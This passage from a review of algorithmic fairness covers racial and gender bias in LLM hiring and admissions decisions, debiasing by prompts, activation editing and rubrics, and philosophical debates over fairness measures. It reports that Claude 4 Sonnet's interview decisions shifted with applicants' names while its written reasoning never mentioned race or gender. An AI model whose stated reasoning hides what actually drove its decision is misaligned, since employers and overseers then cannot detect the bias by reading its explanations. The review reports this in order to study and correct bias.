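The researchers then made the prompts more like an employer's by adding a company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page and, in some versions, an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared, even though the anti-bias instructions were still in place. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. When the company was Meta and the models answered only yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude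 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

The gaps stayed about the same after the researchers deleted all phrases like "people from all backgrounds", which appears in Meta's description of its culture, so such phrases don't seem to explain why the models favoured minorities. The models may instead have learned that large American companies tend to favour minority applicants. Researchers could test this by inventing companies with different reputations.

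Asking the models to reason step by step removed the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10 percent. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this stricter version because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. So the benefit of reasoning that Apsel and Jones found in a word association test does not reliably extend to hiring.

Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the written reasoning. The researchers then looked closely at a case in which Claude 4 Sonnet chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the name, but its reasoning never mentioned this. An employer would therefore have found the bias by comparing decisions on paired résumés, but not by checking the model's explanations.

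These prompts still lacked detailed job descriptions, so the gaps may be a different size in real recruitment. But the result shows that a company can't confirm an instruction works by testing it on a simpler prompt than the one it will actually use.

Smaller models can respond to such instructions even less predictably. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B to accept or reject invented applicants to universities and jobs. They tried each applicant's qualifications with Asian, Black, Latino and white names. Their BiasScore is the standard deviation of the four decisions on each applicant, with acceptance counted as 1 and rejection as 0, averaged over all applicants and multiplied by 100.

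A set of qualifications scores 0 if all four decisions agree, about 43 if one group's decision differs from the other three, and 50 if the groups split two against two. Gemma's score for university admissions was 13.5, so the name must have changed the decision for at least one group in roughly 27 to 31 percent of cases. The table shows the effect of adding a sentence to the prompt.

| Instruction to Gemma | BiasScore | Average acceptance rate |
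|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55% |
| Do not discriminate | 19.6 | 30% |
| Do not discriminate, because it is illegal and unethical | 23.1 | 42% |
| It is very important that race does not influence the decision | 5.5 | 4% |
| We do not support affirmative action | 0.0 | 0% |

Two of the four instructions made the bias worse. The other two lowered the score mainly by making Gemma reject nearly everyone, and a model that rejects everyone treats all races equally. Llama accepted almost all applicants under most of the instructions. A bias score can therefore improve while the model becomes useless, so anyone testing a correction also needs to report the acceptance rate.

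### Changing the model's internal state

Developers can also change a model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. If a direction in these lists represents race, a developer can change the activations along that direction, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues changed word vectors. Karvonen and Marks used a version of this method called affine concept editing.

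They first ran each model on simple invented prompts with names that suggested different races and sexes, and recorded the activations. From these they calculated a direction u, of length 1, that separates Black names from white ones, and a neutral point b on that direction. They did the same for sex. Then, at every layer and for every word the model processed, they replaced the activations v with:

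v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose that v · u is usually about 4 for one race and 2 for the other, and that b is 3. The formula subtracts 1.2 along u for a résumé with a value of 4.2 and adds 1.1 for one with a value of 1.9, so both end up at 3 on the race direction. Everything at right angles to that direction stays the same.

The step for word vectors corresponds to setting b to zero. In early trials, this simpler edit worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but severely damaged the Gemma-3 models. Karvonen and Marks suggest that these models' unusually large activations may be the cause. For example, if every normal value lies between 2 and 4, the model has never had to process a zero.

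The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point in most tests and less than 2.5 in all of them, including those with company descriptions and strict selection. In tests without racially distinctive names, the models favoured applicants with links to historically Black colleges. The edit largely removed this preference too, although the researchers had not used college links to find the race direction. This is encouraging in view of Gonen and Goldberg's result, because it suggests that the edit did more than break the link between race and names.

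To measure the cost, the researchers compared scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, before and after the edit.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The loss was tiny for two models but nearly 4 points for the smallest. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the share of candidates they accepted by at most 1.8 points, so it did not equalise the groups by accepting or rejecting everyone. Making the edit requires access to a model's activations, so an employer who uses GPT-4o or Claude over the internet would have to rely on OpenAI or Anthropic to do it. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning a model on fair decisions would work as well.

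### Edits that do not carry over

Nguyen and Tan edited their two small models in a different way. They reasoned that if they copied the part of the activations that represents race from one applicant's run into another's, the model should decide as if the second applicant had the first one's name. They used training to find the set of directions that came closest to this effect. For Gemma, the best set spanned 500 of the 2,048 dimensions, and copying it produced the expected decision in up to 85 percent of cases. They then tried to correct the bias by either replacing this part of the activations with its average over all races or deleting it. The table shows the share of university applicants that Gemma accepted.

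| Edit | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| Average over races | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| Delete race | 61.3% | 63.8% | 64.5% | 62.3% |

In admissions, averaging cut the BiasScore from 13.5 to 5.8 but overcorrected. Black applicants went from 12 points behind white applicants to 5 points ahead. Deletion worked better, lowering the score to 2.6. In hiring, however, deletion made Gemma reject every applicant, while averaging reduced the score from 8.6 to 5.3. Neither edit corrected Llama's hiring decisions.

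The corrections worked poorly outside the setting where the researchers developed them. Averaging based on the admissions prompts reduced bias in hiring from 7.3 to 2.7, but deleting 500 dimensions at random reduced it almost as much, to 4.0. When the researchers presented the same admissions data as a bulleted list, averaging cut Gemma's acceptance rate from about 41 percent to 4 percent.

They also tried stating each applicant's race instead of giving a name. Before any edit, Gemma accepted only 19 percent of white applicants and 57 percent of Black applicants, although it had favoured white applicants when names implied race. Averaging helped here, but no more than crudely replacing all of the layer's activations with their average. The reversal is further evidence that tests that name a race in the prompt can miss or misrepresent how a model treats the same people when their race is only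 implied.

Several differences could explain why Karvonen and Marks's edit carried over better. Their models had 12 to 27 billion adjustable numbers, compared with 2 or 3 billion in Nguyen and Tan's, and larger models may represent race more consistently. They also edited one race direction at every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of dimensions at one layer. Finally, Nguyen and Tan's search favored directions that changed the yes-or-no answer, so it may have found how the model turned race into a decision for one particular prompt, which would not help with another prompt. Researchers would need to test both methods on the same models to separate these explanations.

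In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) tried to find individual neurons, the units within a layer, that carry information about race. They examined versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion adjustable numbers, using toxic statements about minorities and sentences from hospital notes. After training a simple classifier to recognise race from the activations, they looked for neurons whose output pointed in the direction the classifier had learned. They interpreted each neuron by checking which words it made more likely.

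The neurons responded to various things associated with race in text. One Llama neuron responded strongly to "Beijing" and "China", another to Chinese surnames, and some neurons linked to Native Americans to words about colonisation. In the hospital notes, a patient's country of origin or language could act as a cue, for example when the patient needed a Spanish interpreter. The pattern varied between models.

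The researchers then reversed the effect of the neurons they had selected. This changed some of the biased predictions, but much of the bias remained. They had searched only the last four layers and kept only neurons whose meaning was clear, so other neurons could have produced the remaining bias. The result is evidence against fixes that switch off a handful of neurons, but not against affine concept editing, because a single direction in the activations can combine small contributions from thousands of neurons.

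### Post-training that makes a model less aware of race

Companies do most of their work against bias in post-training. The hiring audits did not compare the same model before and after post-training, but *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for Llama 3 70B. Some of its 9,232 prompts asked openly how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Post-training cut the share of biased answers to such questions from 49.6 to 8.1 percent.

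In the other prompts, the model itself had to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". Its pairings matched the stereotype 64.1 percent of the time before post-training and 91.4 percent afterwards, compared with 50 percent for random pairing.

The researchers traced this to the two meanings of "black" and "white". Using the smaller Llama 3 8B, they copied the activations for these words from the pairing prompts into a question about whether a word referred to race or colour. In the post-trained model, the copied activations pushed the answer towards "colour" as strongly as activations from prompts explicitly about colour. Without post-training, they pushed it slightly towards "race". Sun and colleagues think post-training teaches a model to avoid stereotypes when it recognises that race is involved, but also makes it less likely to recognise this in an ambiguous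 prompt.

Another reading is that racial bias did not increase. If the model interprets "black" as a colour, it may pair it with "guilty" because of phrases such as "a black mark", without associating Black people with guilt. The researchers' test with names such as DeShawn and Jake supports this reading, because the post-trained model gave the stereotyped answer 38.5 percent of the time, below the neutral 50 percent. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial, whatever its cause. By that standard the bias rose, and a reader who saw the pairings might well find them racist. But the pairings are weak evidence about how the model would treat a Black job applicant.

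To test their explanation, the researchers tried to make the model represent race more strongly by taking activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserting them into the pairing prompts. In Llama 3 8B, the average share of stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. The edit worked best in the early layers.

Fine-tuning on 431 examples had a larger effect, reducing the share to 42.4 percent. But it is a less convincing test of the explanation than inserting the activations, which taught the model nothing new. One example answer says that Black and white employees often experience workplace policies differently because of "disparities in enforcement and corporate bias". Training on such answers teaches the model that the words refer to race, but it also teaches the model to talk about discrimination, and either lesson could have changed the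 pairings.

The fine-tuning also made the model less likely to give clear answers on a standard bias test. The original model failed to give one 0.7 percent of the time, compared with 16.8 percent after the researchers fine-tuned all its layers. The fine-tuned model often responded with positive statements about race instead of choosing an option, even when the question contained the information needed to answer it. Fine-tuning only the early layers reduced the failure rate to 3.7 percent and removed just as much of the bias in the pairings.

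Sun and colleagues improved their model by adding information about race, while Karvonen and Marks improved theirs by removing it. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. A résumé reviewer doesn't need to know the applicant's race, but someone who must pair "black" with either "wallet" or "revolver" has to realise that the answer could insult people.

### When ignoring race gives the wrong answer

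Some questions have different correct answers for different groups. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 earlier tests of fairness in language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models recognise when group differences matter. Half call for treating two groups the same, and half call for distinguishing between them. For example, a synagogue hiring an executive director may under US law restrict its search to Jews.

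They use two measures:

DiffAware = correct distinctions ÷ all questions that call for a distinction

CtxtAware = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made when the groups should be treated the same)

Suppose a model chooses the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and also singles out a group in 300 of 1,000 questions that don't. Its DiffAware is 600/1,000, or 0.60, and its CtxtAware is 600/(600 + 300), or 0.67. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored 0.95 or higher on two popular bias tests but rarely reached 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models did better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware, which suggests that making models more capable won't solve this problem by itself.

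The researchers then added four debiasing prompts from earlier studies to three of the larger models. DiffAware fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would say, when told to be fair, that neither sex was. The main exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could argue for asylum. The researchers suspect that the models saw denying asylum to both groups as the more biased answer. Prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, because the models now made distinctions where they shouldn't.

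The same confusion can appear in a product. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazis, and Wang and colleagues open their paper with this example. A rule that varies the race of the people in every picture would have this result. It would correct an image generator that drew every surgeon as white but misrepresent the German army in 1943. This overcorrection is easy to recognise because the historical record shows what the pictures should have looked like. Wang and colleagues found a similar error in text, when Gemini suggested that Benedict Cumberbatch play the last emperor of China.

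Four of the researchers' eight question sets are descriptive and concern law, religion or employment statistics. The other four are normative, so the answers depend on values. One normative question is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black or white management analysts, and the answer marked as correct is Black Americans. Someone who opposes affirmative action would choose "no additional effort is needed for either group" without making a factual error. The researchers accept this, and advise users to choose the sets that fit their own purposes and values and not to average the scores. The debiasing prompts changed the normative answers much more than the descriptive ones.

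Newer work suggests that models can make more of these distinctions than their first answers show. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models default to treating everyone the same because it is easier than working out whether a difference matters. They had models first decide whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, then answer the question using that decision. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four normative sets, and the two-step method gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and set.

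The method's success fits their explanation, but the first step also tells the model that different treatment may be right, which could raise DiffAware by itself. To test this, the researchers tried a prompt that only defined the two principles, and the two-step method beat it in nearly all cases. They also found that giving a model the correct answer to the first step did not always improve its final decision and sometimes made it worse. Because they used only the normative sets, a higher score means closer agreement with the values behind those questions.

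### Learning from biased decisions

The corrections to language models described so far do not help when a company trains a scoring model on its own past decisions, which may have been unfair. The makers of the health score could replace cost with a better label, but an employer usually does not have one. An employer that reweights the old cases, as Amsterdam did, has to assume where and how the bias entered.

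Isley, Gaebler and Goel studied this problem in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. Like the work on word vectors, their experiment concerned gender rather than race. Admissions officers had given each applicant a score from 4 to 20, which the researchers treated as the truth. They then created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's, each by an average of b points, so they knew exactly how much bias a model could inherit.

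The usual approach is to have a language model turn each application into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and train a second model to predict scores from it. The researchers had removed gender from the data, but the embeddings still revealed it almost perfectly. They measured bias as the average difference in predicted score between a male and a female version of the same application, and showed that it should be:

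bias = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912

The 0.912 measures how strongly the embedding changes when an application changes from female to male. If it were zero, the bias in the labels would not affect the difference between the male and female versions' scores. With b at 1, the male version scores about 1.15 points higher. With b at 2.5, a policy of admitting the top fifth of applicants lets in almost no women. The −0.67 is a small preference for women that the model had even with the original scores.

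Three common remedies had drawbacks. Redaction, which removes names, pronouns and other gendered words before creating the embedding, left enough traces for a program to rank a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman 81 percent of the time. Another method removes all information about gender from the embedding. If it succeeds completely, the model must admit men and women at the same rate, which is called statistical parity, even if one group is better qualified and the developer did not intend this result. A third method averages the predictions for the male and female versions of each application. This guarantees that both versions are treated equally, but it admitted fewer women and a weaker class than the researchers' own method did.

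Their method instead gives the model only information that experts consider relevant. With the admissions staff, they drew up a rubric of 396 items, such as grades in particular courses, years of work in different sectors and the strength of recommendation letters. A language model scored every application on each item, and the researchers trained their scoring model on these numbers alone. Even when trained on heavily biased labels, this model gave male and female versions of an application almost the same score. The class it admitted was also the most balanced and had the highest original scores. Adding the ordinary embedding back in made the model better at predicting the biased labels but worse at predicting the original scores.

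The test somewhat favours the rubric, because the same admissions office supplied both the rubric and the scores that the researchers treated as correct. Bias can also return through the rubric's weights. If women are more likely to have worked in public service, a model trained on labels biased against women may learn to give such work too little credit. This danger could be greater with race, because an applicant's previous university is reasonable to consider but may also be a strong proxy for race. Isley and colleagues add that a rubric takes a lot of time and expertise to write, and that one that leaves out group membership can't support affirmative action.

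A developer could also leave the labels and the model alone and change the cutoff. If a model's scores were two points too low for every woman, a cutoff two points lower for women would cancel the error. But this works only if someone knows the size of the error. The researchers knew it only because they had introduced the error themselves. This method also treats applicants differently by sex, as the bank in the earlier loan example did by race. Moving a single cutoff for everyone, as in the British face recognition test, avoids this unequal treatment, but a group whose scores are wrongly low remains at a disadvantage wherever the cutoff is.

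### Which failures are technical

One way to classify these failures is to ask whether people with different politics would agree on what the model should have done. They would agree that Gemma should not reject every applicant when someone asks it to be fair, that women are overrepresented in some occupations, and that the Nazis were not racially diverse. These are technical failures, for which a developer can write down the correct output, measure how often a method produces it, and try another method.

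The prompt told the models to ignore race, so the hiring gaps that Karvonen and Marks found are also technical failures. Their edit brought the models much closer to ignoring race. This is the best evidence so far against Resnik's view that harmful bias is inevitable in models like today's, but it covers only hiring decisions, a few open models, and racial cues from names and colleges. None of the corrections described here was tested on African American English, where the biases in newer models are largest.

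The source of those hiring gaps is harder to classify. If Törnberg is right that developers overcorrected the bias that is easiest to audit, they may have aimed for equal treatment and missed. Or they may never have decided how equal the treatment should be, and trained the model until it stopped producing answers that looked racist. A better training method would fix the first problem but not the second. None of these experiments addresses the moral question of whether favouring a disadvantaged group is wrong.

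Other results depend entirely on which differences between groups a test's writers think should count. The model that declines to recommend extra effort for Black management analysts scores low on Wang and colleagues' test, but would score high on one written by opponents of affirmative action. An instruction such as "be unbiased" doesn't specify which test to satisfy. Developers can't avoid the choice by making a model more or less aware of race in general. The same setting would have to work for résumés, asylum law and pictures of the past, so someone has to specify which differences should count for each use.

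## Moral arguments and surveys on which fairness measure is right

Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about which fairness measure to give up, a question left open by the proofs that followed the COMPAS dispute. A bank's lending rule illustrates their disagreement.

### One lending model under three rules

Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply to a bank that has money for 1,000 loans. Its scoring model sorts them into four bands by risk of default. The scores are calibrated for both groups, so 10 percent of the white applicants and 10 percent of the Black applicants in the 10 percent band would default.

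| Risk of default | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 200 |
| 10% | 200 | 200 |
| 20% | 300 | 200 |
| 50% | 100 | 400 |

With a single cutoff, the bank lends to the 600 white and 400 Black applicants whose risk is 10 percent or less. A false positive is a refusal to someone who would have repaid. To equalise the false positive rates without making more loans, the bank has to move 70 loans from white applicants in the 10 percent band to Black applicants in the 20 percent band. To equalise the approval rates, it has to move 100.

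| | Single cutoff | Equal false positive rates | Equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 600 | 530 | 500 |
| Black applicants approved | 400 | 470 | 500 |
| False positive rate, white | 34% | 42% | 45% |
| False positive rate, Black | 49% | 42% | 38% |
| Total defaults | 70 | 77 | 80 |

If the bank equalises false positive rates, 70 white applicants lose a loan, 63 of whom would have repaid it. Of the 70 Black applicants who gain a loan, 56 repay and 14 default, and those 14 may be worse off than if the bank had refused them. The bank has seven more defaults overall. Equalising approval rates moves another 30 loans from white to Black applicants, and the bank then refuses a larger share of reliable white applicants than of reliable Black ones.

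The steps so far involve only prediction and arithmetic, but choosing a column requires the bank to make a value judgment. Suppose a default harms a borrower as much as a repaid loan helps one, and count each as 1. A loan to a white applicant in the 10 percent band is then worth 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, on average, and a loan to a Black applicant in the 20 percent band is worth 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. Moving the loan from the white applicant to the Black applicant is an improvement only if the bank gives outcomes for Black applicants at least a third more weight (0.8 ÷ 0.6). The single cutoff gives both groups the same weight, which is also a value judgment, because repayment data cannot determine the right weight.

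### Whether recorded differences are real

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that the choice of rule also depends on an assumption about the data. They distinguish the quality a decision-maker cares about from the data used to measure it. For example, a college might want applicants with grit but have only their answers to a questionnaire about it.

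One possible assumption, which Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get", is that the records closely match the quality. The other, "we're all equal", is that every group has roughly the same distribution of the quality, so a large gap in the records must come from how society or the test produced them. The researchers prove that each assumption supports a different policy. If the records are accurate, a college can be fair by treating applicants with similar records similarly. If the groups are equal, the college can avoid discrimination by giving the groups similar outcomes.

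A college does harm if it makes the wrong assumption. If the groups really differ in preparation and the college equalises their outcomes, some applicants from the better-prepared group lose places to less-prepared applicants from the other. If the groups are equal and the college trusts a biased test, it rejects some applicants because of the test's error. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) draws on this work to argue that people who seem to disagree about whether to be fair to individuals or to groups are instead making different assumptions of this kind.

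Other evidence can sometimes help test the assumption, though Friedler and colleagues say nobody can test it directly because nobody can observe the quality itself. Hospital records contained a second measure of illness, which exposed the error in using cost to measure it. Friedler and colleagues themselves cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, a US admissions test, work differently for African American pupils. The assumptions are also extremes, since a biased test can exaggerate a difference that is partly real.

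But "we're all equal" has a second meaning that no evidence could refute. Someone may accept that the groups differ and still hold that a college should act as if they did not, because the difference comes from things outside applicants' control, such as the quality of their schools. Friedler and colleagues treat the two meanings as one because the mathematics is the same, but the reasons behind them are quite different. A better test could show that two groups are not equally prepared, but not whether a college should hold applicants responsible for their preparation.

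### The case for a single cutoff

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, think a decision-maker should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same cutoff to everyone. Their argument starts from costs and benefits. Let r be the chance that a defendant will commit a crime if released, b the value of preventing the crime, and c the cost of detaining the defendant. Detention is worthwhile on average when r × b is at least c, or:

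r ≥ c/b

If the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining someone, the court should detain people whose risk is 50 percent or more. If the benefit is four times the harm, the cutoff is 25 percent. As long as the benefits and harms are the same for Black and white defendants, the cutoff should be the same too.

Error rates will still differ, because they depend on everyone above or below the cutoff, including people far from it. Whether the court applies the same standard depends only on how it treats people close to the cutoff. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. It also affects the loan example, where 7.5 percent of the Black borrowers and 6.7 percent of the white borrowers default under the single cutoff, because a larger share of the white borrowers are in the safest band. An auditor who looked only at defaults might conclude that the bank had a laxer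 standard for Black applicants. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) analyzed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that such comparisons can mislead in practice.

A false positive rate can improve for bad reasons. Suppose 1,000 Black defendants would not reoffend if released, and a court detains 200 of them, a false positive rate of 20 percent. The police then start arresting Black people for minor drug offences, which brings in 1,000 new defendants. The court releases them all, and none reoffends. The false positive rate falls to 10 percent, although the police have made life worse for Black residents. Corbett-Davies and Goel also showed that a developer could equalise the false positive rates in the COMPAS data by making the predictions for Black defendants worse, but the rates matched only when those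 predictions were barely better than guessing.

The more efficient way to equalise them is to use separate cutoffs. If 25 percent is the right cutoff for violent crime, the court would have to use about 31 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its explanation requires this order.) The court would then detain white defendants whom it should release, and release Black defendants who are more dangerous. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the victims of those released would mostly be people in their own communities. In a longer paper with the same title, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) conclude that formal fairness rules typically lead to policies that are worse than an available alternative by every goal considered.

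This defence depends on the assumption that costs and benefits are equal. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining a Black defendant might do more social harm, which could justify a higher cutoff, and that a lender might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by using different standards for different groups. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects more broadly that most definitions of bias treat it as a departure from what would maximise the decision-maker's profit, so they reflect the interests of the bank but not those of the people it refuses. Kasy wants researchers to study instead how automated decisions change people's welfare.

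### People, coins and rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden tried to determine which measures fairness really requires by checking which ones an obviously fair program violates. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines giving each person a coin at random and then assigning them at random to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads, which varies from coin to coin. A program predicts whose coins will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if that number is above 0.5.

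Each room has 20 people. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as the labels imply. In room A, the program predicts heads for the 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and is right about 9 of them. It predicts tails for the other 8 and is right about 7. In room B, it is right about 6 of the 10 people for whom it predicts heads and 6 of the 10 for whom it predicts tails.

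| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads among those predicted heads | 75% | 60% |

The program ignores the rooms, relies only on the relevant fact, and makes the best predictions anyone could make. Hedden concludes that it treats nobody unfairly because of their room. But it violates ten of the eleven measures on his list, including error rate balance, predictive parity and statistical parity, and satisfies only calibration within groups. If a perfectly fair program can violate a measure, that measure cannot be a requirement of fairness. The rooms also have equal base rates, so the conflict between the measures does not explain these violations. The program makes more mistakes in room B because those coins are closer to even and harder to predict.

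The example leaves open whether calibration is a requirement. Hedden's separate reason for accepting it as one is that, without calibration, a decision-maker would have to interpret the same score differently depending on a person's group.

Hedden admits that rooms are unlike races. Nobody has oppressed people for being in room B, and being there does not affect how a coin lands. In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022) argue that this kind of example also differs from normal prediction. Each label describes a person's own coin, whereas a credit score is based on what happened to similar people. They consider this difference morally important, so a fairness measure that is unnecessary for coins might still be necessary for loans.

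Hedden partly answers this by replacing the coins with real behaviour, such as reoffending, and again assigning people to rooms at random. The rooms still seem irrelevant. But this version assumes that each person's score is their true probability of the behaviour, which a model trained on other people cannot guarantee. A critic could also argue more narrowly that equal error rates are required only between groups with a history like that of Black and white Americans, a claim the coin example does not refute.

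In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Lily Hu (2024) criticizes calibration as a fairness measure because everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose 20 percent of both Black and white people with a certain score default, but the rate is 10 percent for Black women and 30 percent for Black men. The score is calibrated by race. For a Black woman, it means a 20 percent risk if a lender classes her as Black and a 10 percent risk if the lender classes her as a Black woman, and calibration gives no reason to prefer the first answer. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A developer cannot solve it by calibrating the score for every possible group. Only a perfect model could meet that standard, because one such group consists of all the people about whom the model is wrong.

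Hu's argument weakens the usual reason for valuing calibration, but it does not favour error rate balance, because Hu thinks the same problem affects every attempt to get from group statistics to fairness for individuals. It is also easy to discriminate with calibrated scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that looks only at applicants' postcodes. If half the people in a mostly Black area have a 5 percent risk and the other half a 35 percent risk, the bank can give all of them a calibrated score of 20 percent and refuse them all. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that calibration isn't necessary for fairness either. It says that people do not regard an ordinary hiring process as unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and that there is no reason to judge algorithms differently.

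### Beliefs and decisions

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that calibration and predictive parity are the wrong measures of fairness because they concern what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness mostly concerns what the judge does. A juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. The juror's belief is the same in both trials, but the right decision differs because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful order to pay damages.

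Hellman's example of an exam shows why equal accuracy is not enough. An A is about equally reliable for both sexes, since 75 percent of the women and 76 percent of the men who get one are well prepared. Yet 60 of the 66 well-prepared women get an A, compared with only 16 of the 38 well-prepared men. The well-prepared men have an obvious complaint, and the fact that an A is about equally reliable for both sexes does not answer it.

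Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which can show how a decision-maker weighs the two kinds of mistake. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing one terrorist, while criminal courts are supposed to let many guilty people go to avoid convicting one innocent person. For COMPAS, the ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. The program seems to have treated Black defendants as airport security would and white defendants as a criminal court would.

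Hellman concedes that this appearance can mislead, for the reason Corbett-Davies and Goel give. A court that applied the same standard to everyone would still get different ratios if it had stronger evidence of risk against more people in one group. So Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to spend more on checking the data and to ask whether the decision would extend an earlier injustice, not as proof of unfairness. The measure is therefore useful as a warning, but the bank in the loan example can't use it to decide which column to choose.

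Patty and Penn (2023) prove in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* that, under certain conditions, error rate balance is equivalent to envy freeness, which broadly means that nobody would rather be in someone else's position. This gives another reason to care about error rates, because envy freeness, unlike calibration, concerns how people fare under the decisions.

Scholars also disagree about whose welfare to count. The law professor Aziz Huq argues that a court should consider the effect on Black people as a whole, including those whom detention protects from crime. Hellman replies that if the exam gives low grades to well-prepared men, unprepared men who never took it may face less competition for jobs, but this does not help the men with the wrong grades. Her reply works if fairness is owed to the people whom the program scores, but it does not show that a court may ignore everyone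 else when it decides what to do overall.

### What the institution does with the prediction

Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that all these positions focus too narrowly on the moment of decision. Suppose a program predicted crime perfectly, so that calibration and error rate balance no longer conflicted. Green believes discrimination has left Black Americans in conditions that lead to more crime, so a court that relied on the program would still jail a larger share of Black defendants, punishing Black communities for conditions others had imposed on them.

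Green proposes reducing the differences between groups before anyone makes a prediction, and reducing the harm to people whom the program scores badly. In university admissions, a government could do the first by improving the schools that Black pupils attend, and the second by creating more ways to earn a good living without a degree. In bail decisions, a court could stop treating jail as the natural response to a high score. Hellman cites a similar proposal by Sandra Mayson, under which high-risk defendants would get more support, so a false positive would matter much less.

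Hedden agrees that the program is often the wrong thing to change, and compares it to a charge for driving in a city at busy times. The charge reduces traffic but takes a larger share of poor drivers' income. A government would do better to keep the charge simple and cut taxes for low earners than to complicate the charge with exemptions.

Such reforms take years, however, and the people who build or use a program usually have no power to make them. A judge who agrees with Green must still decide whom to release in the meantime. Green's argument is most useful to a legislature that has not yet decided what should happen to people with high scores. Hedden accepts that an institution may sometimes have to change or abandon a fair program because of its effects.

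### Whether an accurate generalisation can wrong someone

Most of these arguments concern decisions about many people. Someone may also object that judging a particular person by their race wrongs them, even when the statistics are correct. Philosophers often discuss a case from 1995, when a woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington handed her coat check to the African American historian John Hope Franklin and asked him to fetch her coat. Franklin was hosting a dinner there and was about to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom.

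Suppose nine out of ten Black men in the club that evening were staff. It would then be accurate to think that Franklin was probably staff. One view is that the woman's belief wronged nobody, because beliefs should follow the evidence, and that her only fault was acting on it when she could have asked him. Other philosophers, including Rima Basu and Sarah Moss, defend moral encroachment, the view that the moral stakes can affect whether a belief is justified. On this view, the woman would have needed stronger evidence because the mistake would be so insulting.

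The guess is insulting partly because of who is misjudged. If every guest used the same rule, they would be right nine times out of ten, but every mistake would be about a Black guest. White guests would never have to prove that they belonged. A single wrong guess may be trivial, but the same people face such guesses repeatedly, in shops and banks as well as clubs.

Refusing to use an accurate generalisation can also hurt people. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A court that ignored sex would therefore detain some women who were less likely to reoffend than some of the men it released. Suppose, similarly, that a lender's data showed a 12 percent risk of default for Black applicants and 10 percent for white applicants with identical finances. If the lender ignored race and treated everyone as an 11 percent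 risk, white applicants would pay slightly more than their group's risk justified.

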